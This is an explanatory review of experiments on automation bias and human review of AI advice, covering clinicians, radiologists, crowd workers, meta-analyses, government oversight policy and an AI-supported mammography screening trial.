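*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors given altered advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

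Both groups had error-free advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the three altered cases and was about 28 points there. The doctors given wrong advice would then still have put the right diagnosis first in somewhat more than half of the altered cases. Some of them may not have looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

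No group of doctors diagnosed the same cases without AI, so the 14 points include both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of correct advice.

### What an unaided group adds

An older experiment on electronic prescribing did include unaided decisions. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the prescribing system raised an alert about the unsafe medicine. For another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. For the other three, the students knew the system wasn't checking for errors. They could open a drug reference at any time.

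| Decision support | Students missed the unsafe medicine | Students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students missed the unsafe medicine 69.5 percentage points more often with wrong decision support than with correct decision support. They missed it about half the time with no decision support. Compared with that baseline, wrong decision support raised the rate of misses by 28.7 points, and correct decision support lowered it by 40.8. Students seldom left out a safe medicine unless an alert warned against it, so false alerts caused about 57 points of the 59-point difference in this error between wrong and correct decision support.

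A wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT is more like a false alert than a missing one, because it directs the doctor to a particular wrong answer. If that analogy holds, most of the loss in the Pakistani trial would be harm from the wrong advice. But the doctors given error-free advice may also have scored higher than they would have alone, and nobody measured by how much.

Lyell and colleagues also interrupted some students and added medicines and patient details to some scenarios. Neither change significantly affected how often students followed wrong advice from the decision support. Under the attention model of complacency, the extra demands should have made students check less. But students working without decision support didn't miss significantly more unsafe medicines in the longer scenarios either, so the demands may have been too light to have an effect.

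Experienced doctors can make the same kind of prescribing error as students. Lyell and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners changed correct prescribing decisions to incorrect ones after receiving wrong advice.

### Whether a colleague would mislead doctors as much

In response to the Pakistani trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors. If it misleads them just as much, the trial shows that bad advice is harmful, but not that advice from a machine has any special effect.

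Testing whether doctors trust a machine's mistakes more than a person's would require two more groups, both told that a colleague wrote the recommendations. One would receive the same six recommendations with the same three errors. The other would receive the error-free recommendations, because doctors may also use a colleague's correct advice differently. If the errors lower scores by the same number of points whether the advice is attributed to ChatGPT or a colleague, the cause is a general willingness to take advice. If they lower scores more under ChatGPT's name, doctors trust the machine's mistakes more.

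The reply affects the explanation for these errors more than the risk to a hospital. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis has failed as a reviewer, whether it came from a chatbot or a colleague. A chatbot can also give an opinion on every case, which a colleague is usually too busy to do.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used only correct advice, and physicians were most accurate when that advice was labelled as coming from an AI and came with marks on the X-ray.

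Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a human analyst. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation with one of the two labels and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the label, whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

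Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 6.1% when it was a human analyst. In a comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries, who had done the same experiment in 2022, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. The difference between AI and human advisers was not statistically significant in either group, but these rates combine right and wrong advice. The researchers reported how often people followed wrong advice from the AI but not from the human analyst, so their paper doesn't directly answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although their data probably could.

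The description of the adviser mattered more to the cadets. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they believed it was extensively tested and 4.6% when they believed it was still in testing. That was sensible given what they knew, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" advisers were no more accurate.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes a chatbot's advice seem more reliable than it is. Experiments that attribute the same text to both a chatbot and a colleague also can't test whether this leads people to trust chatbots more than colleagues, because the wording is equally fluent in both cases.

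### Correct judgments that experts abandon

Another way to measure the harm is to record what each person decides before seeing the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The errors came from a working AI and were not planted by the researchers. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

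An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 of them, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%.

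On this measure, the AI's influence made more correct judgments wrong than wrong ones correct, yet the experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds. This can happen because a small change that crosses the threshold can make a correct judgment wrong, while a large improvement that stays on one side of it doesn't affect the measure.

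The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, but an expert could abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one only when the first judgment was right and the AI was wrong. Many of the estimates didn't meet that condition, so the 7% understates the chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice. If 140 estimates met it, for example, the experts gave in on 27% of those.

Some of the 38 reversals might also have happened without the AI. Experts who judge tumour percentages by eye often disagree with one another, and an expert who says 28% one day could easily say 23% two weeks later. A second unaided round would have shown how often this happens. Without one, it is also hard to interpret the researchers' estimate that the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 compared with 0.55). A second look at the image would probably bring some estimates closer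 to the truth, and therefore closer to a reasonably accurate AI's figure, even if the experts never saw it.

Experts can also change correct answers for reasons other than following wrong AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI. With the AI, they corrected 384 mistakes and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's main recommendation was correct, so following it can't explain the change.

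*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* includes the kind of control that the pathology study lacks. An AI produced suggestions during simulated consultations, but only some of the doctors could see them. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who couldn't see it. Counting every match as automation bias would therefore overstate it, because some doctors made the same mistake without seeing the AI's diagnosis. The difference of about 16 points between the groups could be due to chance (p = .09).

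Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure worsened automation bias. The experts abandoned 19 correct judgments in each condition, but their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the ten-second limit and 19 points without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily produce that gap. There is better evidence that the experts moved closer to the AI's figure in general when they had less time.

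### Experts and crowd workers

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who have little reason to care about the task. Nine of the studies in their survey found the bias and four did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and gave them tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts a task unlike their own work. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence, and all four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. The subtotals for the studies that found bias add up to ten, not nine, so Ziadeh and Knoche must have miscounted, but one study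 wouldn't change the pattern.

The pattern is plausible, since crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly. But a count of studies gives equal weight to large experiments and to small ones that could easily have missed an effect. The tasks also differed, and most studies that found bias asked people to predict an uncertain future, which is harder than judging something already in front of them. The survey therefore can't show whether the pattern comes from expertise, motivation or the difficulty of the task.

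Giving experts and crowd workers the same task is a better way to compare them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) had tutors and people from Prolific, another site for recruiting paid participants, make decisions about tutoring. When an AI supplied a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors gave wrong answers 66% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. The two groups didn't differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors were somewhat harder to mislead.

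Studies of radiologists with different amounts of experience show a similar pattern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The suggestions were right for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans, with and without AI. The table's columns for this study cover scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

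| Readers' experience | Mammograms: rated correctly with right suggestion | Mammograms: rated correctly with wrong suggestion | Brain scans: rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans: rated unremarkable with false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The most experienced readers in the brain-scan study weren't swayed at all. The results may differ partly because nobody in the mammography study rated the images without a suggestion, so the fall in accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% includes the effect of losing correct advice. The brain-scan study included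 unaided readings, but each experience group contributed only 30 readings in each condition, apparently from three people.

The West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against the picture. The cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals apparently include the half of rounds in which the advice was correct, because they nearly match the number of easy rounds with any AI advice. In a further analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

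The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but they didn't assign anyone to receive either. They also surveyed the two groups three years apart, and people became much more familiar with AI during that time. The cadets were far better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

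Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all rounds. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so anyone who already agreed with the AI seems to have counted as rejecting it. The figure therefore probably doesn't measure distrust. If half of the rounds had correct advice, cadets "rejected" it about nine times out of ten, which makes sense only if most had already given the same answer.

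The reviews found that experts are less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found the same for more self-confident people. The more experienced experts in the pathology study also relied less on the AI.

Resisting AI advice leads to errors when the advice is correct. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In the ear-disease study, otology professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, compared with 80% for junior residents. When the professors rejected the recommendation, their final diagnosis was right only 42% of the time.

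Expertise therefore probably reduces commission errors without removing them. The trial in Pakistan and the mammography study both found large effects among professionals doing their own kind of work, so unmotivated crowd workers can't fully explain automation bias.

### What planted errors can say about ordinary practice

In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations given to the altered group were wrong. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score for that case by about 28 points compared with a correct one, a tool that is wrong in one case in 20 would lower the average score by 1.4 points, not 14. The 14-point figure depends as much on the researchers' choice of error rate as on the doctors' behaviour.

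How often the advice is wrong can determine whether decision support seems to help. In the prescribing experiment, students could make two errors per scenario. They averaged 0.57 errors without decision support, 0.14 with correct support and 1.42 with wrong support. Because the support was wrong half the time, they averaged 0.78 errors with it, more than without it. If it had been wrong in 5% of scenarios and the students had behaved the same way, they would have averaged 0.20.

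The students might have checked less if the system had seldom failed. But even if they had made both errors every time the support was wrong, a 5% failure rate would have produced 0.23 errors per scenario, less than half of the unaided figure. This calculation counts all errors equally and applies only to students who missed half of the unsafe medicines on their own. An experienced pharmacist would miss fewer and so gain less from the alerts.

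Frequent errors make people more alert only if they notice them. The doctors in Pakistan saw just six cases, and a doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have had little reason to become more careful. Instructions can also make people less alert. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, when the system failed in half of the scenarios that had decision support.

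The effect of wrong advice depends on which cases the AI gets wrong, as well as how often. A researcher can insert a mistake into a case that most doctors would get right unaided, so nearly every doctor who then gets it wrong has been misled. In the simulated consultations, many doctors made the AI's mistake without seeing its advice, which suggests that a working AI is more likely to fail on difficult cases. Wrong advice does less additional harm in such cases, because the doctor might have been wrong anyway. But the mistakes are also harder to catch, so more of them may get past the reviewer.

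Trials with planted errors can't show how often reviewers in a clinic will approve a mistake. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, as does *Augmentation or erosion?* about the mammography study, in which the AI was simulated and 30% of the main set of suggestions were wrong. Mistakes do get past doctors in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. To find out whether patients are better off overall, researchers need trials in working clinics, such as the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography screening.

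Planted errors are better suited to comparing two ways of presenting the same advice, because both groups face the same mistakes. For instance, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning signal with 72 doctors by planting errors in three of six cases. Planted errors also show whether a reviewer can catch a particular kind of mistake at all. An employer can't learn this from ordinary work if nobody knows which outputs were wrong.

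## Comparisons of a machine alone with a machine plus a human reviewer

Adding a human reviewer makes a machine's decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. In the insurance example, the machine alone caught more frauds than the machine with a reviewer. Trials with planted errors can't show whether a reviewer improves accuracy in practice.

### Counting what the reviewer changes

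| | Reviewer keeps the output | Reviewer changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Still right | Wrongly overruled |
| Machine wrong | Still wrong | Corrected |

A reviewer affects accuracy only by changing the machine's outputs. The net effect is the number of errors the reviewer corrects minus the number of correct outputs the reviewer overrules. If there are more than two possible answers, the reviewer may also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged.

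This section covers the changes a person makes to the machine's output, whereas the pathology study counted changes from the experts' own first estimates.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues with an example of each outcome. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified photographs of birds, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. The accuracy figures in the table come from the experiment, but the numbers of corrections and wrong overrulings are invented to match them.

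| Per 100 cases | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone right | 55 | 81 |
| Machine alone right | 73 | 73 |
| Errors corrected (illustration) | 8 of 27 | 20 of 27 |
| Correct outputs overruled (illustration) | 12 of 73 | 3 of 73 |
| Net effect of the reviewer | −4 | +17 |
| Machine plus reviewer right | 69 | 90 |

Other combinations would give the same net effects, but the bird reviewers must have corrected at least 17 of the machine's 27 errors, and the hotel reviewers must have changed at least four correct outputs to incorrect ones.

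Suppose a machine is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share k of its errors and overrules a share w of its correct outputs. The final accuracy is a(1−w) + (1−a)k, which is higher than a only if k/w is greater than a/(1−a). For a machine that is right 73% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overrule a right one. This threshold rises to 19 for a machine that is right 95% of the time, and to 99 at 99%. The bird reviewers in the illustration have a ratio of 18, so they would improve the accuracy of a machine that was right 73% of the time but slightly reduce it if the machine was right 95% of the time.

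### Freedom to adjust an algorithm

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared people who could change an estimate with people who had to accept it. In autumn 2021, 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each student's profile listed nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background. Before every five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected human estimates that were within two percentiles of the model's.

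For 108 participants, the estimate they received became their final answer. The other 184 saw the estimate already filled in and could submit it as it was or change it by any amount. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions but received no feedback during the task.

When choosing between a model and an equally accurate stranger, people who had to accept the estimate chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could change it chose the model 7 percentage points more often. Sele and Chugunova suggest that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they keep some authority over the decision. Those who could change the estimate also felt more confident in their answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that confidence or authority caused them to choose the model more often. Preferring a model to a stranger is also different from preferring it to one's own judgment.

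Accuracy was slightly lower when people could change the estimate. The average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 when they had to accept it (p = .04), an increase of about 3%. These figures combine estimates from the model and from people. For the model's estimates alone, the average error after adjustment was 18.3. That suggests an increase of about 0.9 percentiles, but Sele and Chugunova did not test this comparison.

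The participants changed 63% of the estimates, moving each changed estimate by an average of about 11 percentiles, so they were not simply approving what they were given. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own summary, states that people were less likely to adjust the model's estimates than human ones. In the full results, however, they adjusted both equally often but moved the model's estimates slightly less.

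Participants were also no more likely to change the model's worst estimates. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest, and their changes to the worst ones were smaller. However, participants had only the nine facts that the model had used, so they could not have known when a student did far better than those facts suggested. The result is therefore a reason not to let people adjust a machine's estimates when they have no additional information, whereas a caseworker who has met the applicant does have some.

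### Results from many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Experiments | People with AI compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
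| All | People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | Better of the two alone | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | Better of the two alone | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people | AI alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | People alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People did better with the AI's help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Only the −0.54 figure compares the combination with the machine alone in every case. The "better of the two" is also a slightly unfair standard, because the researchers pick the winner after seeing the scores, and some winners' scores will have been raised by chance.

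Human review is most like a decision task, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is estimated from 34 of the 370 effects and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. But part of the pattern would appear even without better judgment, because a weaker machine makes more errors for the reviewer to correct and produces fewer correct outputs for the reviewer to wrongly change.

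*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. The loss reappears in an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments). The experiments include creative work as well as decisions, so −0.35 does not estimate the effect of human review specifically. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

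Results in the update were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is a reason to test dividing the work, but the experiments that divided it may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. The typical study gave them one session, 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answers. When the AI explained its advice but people got no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, they apparently did better (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). No study varied the feedback, so something else about those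 experiments may explain the difference. Many real reviewers also never find out whether they were right. An employer, for instance, doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have performed.

### Radiologists with information the AI lacked

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were. They also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which gave them information the AI never used. The researchers treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

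The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information of their own, and someone who combined it perfectly with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

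Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing gain with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

For someone who combines the evidence correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the AI's evidence counts only as far as it adds to what they already know. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both drew on the same X-ray.

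For example, suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 20% likely, and the AI's output is ten times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If that evidence is entirely new to the radiologist, the probability should rise to 71%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to 35%. But if the AI has picked up a shadow that the radiologist had already considered, the probability should stay at 20%, and 35% is too high. So the same weights can make a person respond too little to one prediction and too much to another.

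Radiologists who treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading can adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. A prediction of 30% is high for a rare condition, so it seems to be a reason for more concern. But if the radiologist already finds the X-ray very suspicious, the same prediction may be a reason for less concern. This helps explain why the AI's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the predicted probability of disease was very low, but reduced it when the probability was intermediate.

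Whether a radiologist improved on the AI alone also depended on the case. The AI alone did better than a radiologist who saw its prediction when it predicted no disease with high confidence, but radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. For airspace opacity, one of the two main conditions studied, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases if a missed diagnosis is harmful enough. The calculation assumes that radiologists would work the same way once they knew they were getting only selected cases.

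### Too much reliance and too much overruling

A reviewer who approves every output leaves the number of errors unchanged. So does one who changes 20 outputs in every 100, correcting ten errors and introducing ten. A reminder that the machine makes mistakes might get the first reviewer to start checking, but it might also lead the second to overrule more correct outputs. Evidence that the machine is accurate could have the reverse effects.

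In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives three reasons why people overrule AI without justification: they want to contribute, they underestimate AI, and they trust human judgment more. Wanting to contribute could explain why Sele and Chugunova's participants changed so many estimates. Greater trust in human judgment is a poor explanation, because most of the participants preferred the model.

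Both problems occur outside the laboratory. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that London police judged face-recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

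How often reviewers agree with a machine doesn't show which problem they have. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. This may well be over-reliance, but good reviewers would also agree with RisCanvi most of the time if most of its outputs are correct ratings of low risk. Since the staff change 3.2% of the outputs, they can't raise accuracy by more than 3.2 percentage points.

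Making reviewers more willing to intervene tends to mean that they miss fewer of the machine's errors but wrongly change more of its correct outputs, and making them less willing tends to do the reverse. This trade-off appeared when online workers had to type in a correction for every figure they rejected. To reduce both kinds of error, reviewers need information that distinguishes the machine's errors from its correct outputs, such as a patient's history.

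### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each decision without reading it. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green argues that most evidence suggests they don't. The policies that require meaningful input don't define it precisely.

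Green's larger objection is that these rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court acknowledged doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it alters some sentences, and then the doubts about it still matter.

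Human oversight can also shift blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software also blamed the officers. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the investigators because they chose to put such a system into use.

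Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, rather than simply remove the reviewer. The agency would also have to show by experiment that the planned human oversight works, and get public or democratic approval before starting. Green would ban some uses, such as police face recognition, however good the oversight was.

The survey is good evidence that governments rely on human review without showing that it works. It is weaker evidence that oversight rules cause them to adopt bad systems, since an agency that wanted COMPAS might have bought it without those rules. The claim about people's abilities also has exceptions. In one study Green cites, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

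### What average accuracy leaves out

One reply to Green is that review lets people contest a decision. Someone who appeals can supply facts that the machine never had, as Lipps' lawyer did with her bank records. Experiments that give the reviewer and the machine the same information provide little evidence about that kind of review. Green answers that appeals come after the harm and put the burden on the person harmed, who may not know that they can appeal or may not be able to afford it. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but it is not a reason to do without them.

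People may also want a human to be responsible for important decisions, even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova asked their participants how often a person should monitor algorithms that make such decisions, and the average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The participants may not have realised that their own adjustments had made the predictions worse, so it is unclear how much accuracy they would knowingly give up. Some decisions also have no single right answer to score them against. A judge who weighs public safety against a defendant's family circumstances is doing more than predicting. But review makes a decision more legitimate only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change it. Without these, it gives the false reassurance that Green describes.

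Average accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose that, in 10,000 decisions, a reviewer wrongly overrules 50 correct outputs, at £100 each, and corrects 11 errors. Ten of those errors would have cost £100 each and the eleventh £1 million. The reviewer lowers accuracy by 0.39 percentage points but saves £996,000.

Existing experiments can hardly test this argument, because an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases will almost never appear among the 30 that a participant reviews. The benefit also depends on the reviewer noticing the error. Almost any clerk would question a welfare payment of £5 million, but a reviewer may miss a fatal drug dose because it can look much like a safe one.

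Rare disasters also complicate the plan of sending people only the machine's low-confidence cases. The plan saves time and may raise average accuracy, but nobody reviews the cases in which the machine is wrong with high confidence. Reviewing a random sample of high-confidence cases would catch few of these errors, but over time it would show how common they are.

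## Evidence from working systems and from accidents

One way to divide the work is to send people only the cases a machine is unsure about. Researchers in Sweden tested another way in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the test, one radiologist read every mammogram, and an AI's risk score determined which ones a second radiologist also read.

### One radiologist with an AI against two radiologists

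*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

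Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The first three rows of the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the last two follow from the published counts and rates.

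| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without a cancer being found | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

With AI, the radiologists found 76 more cancers in 48,000 fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker, because the difference between 82 and 93 cases could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show only that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 18%.

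The 76 extra cancers also far outnumber the 11 or so interval cancers that screening with AI may have caught in time. Most of the other extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

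### Why the trial does not measure loafing

The trial compares two ways of staffing a screening programme. It counts cancers, recalls and readings, none of which shows how hard anybody looked.

Loafing could have affected either group. In standard screening, each radiologist knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram. In the AI group, radiologists made only about 8,200 more readings than there were women, so at least 84% of the mammograms had a single human reader, who could still rely on the machine. If radiologists tend to make less effort when a colleague is also reading, part of the AI group's advantage may have come from using one reader for most mammograms.

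The trial also can't separate the effects of the AI's two jobs. The highlighted areas may have helped radiologists spot cancers, or the scores may have directed second readings to the mammograms where they were most useful. A third group, in which one radiologist read every mammogram without AI, would have shown how much the AI and the second radiologist each add. To look for automation bias, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists with and without the AI's advice find cancers that it scored as low-risk.

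Still, the arrangement found more cancers than two radiologists did, which limits how much damage the radiologists' reliance on the AI can have done.

Other screening studies make different comparisons. ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with an AI, and AI-STREAM, a Korean study, looked at radiologists who work alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against combining these studies with the Swedish trial.

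| Study | Arrangement with AI | Compared with | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial | One radiologist with AI, or two for the highest scores | Two radiologists | 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist and an AI as the other reader | Two radiologists | 4% more (interval 0% to 9%) |
| AI-STREAM | One radiologist with AI | One radiologist | 5.70 against 5.01 per 1,000 women |

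According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's results. The AI therefore could not lead them to a wrong reading, but separate readings produce more disagreements to settle. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a 38% increase in such cases.

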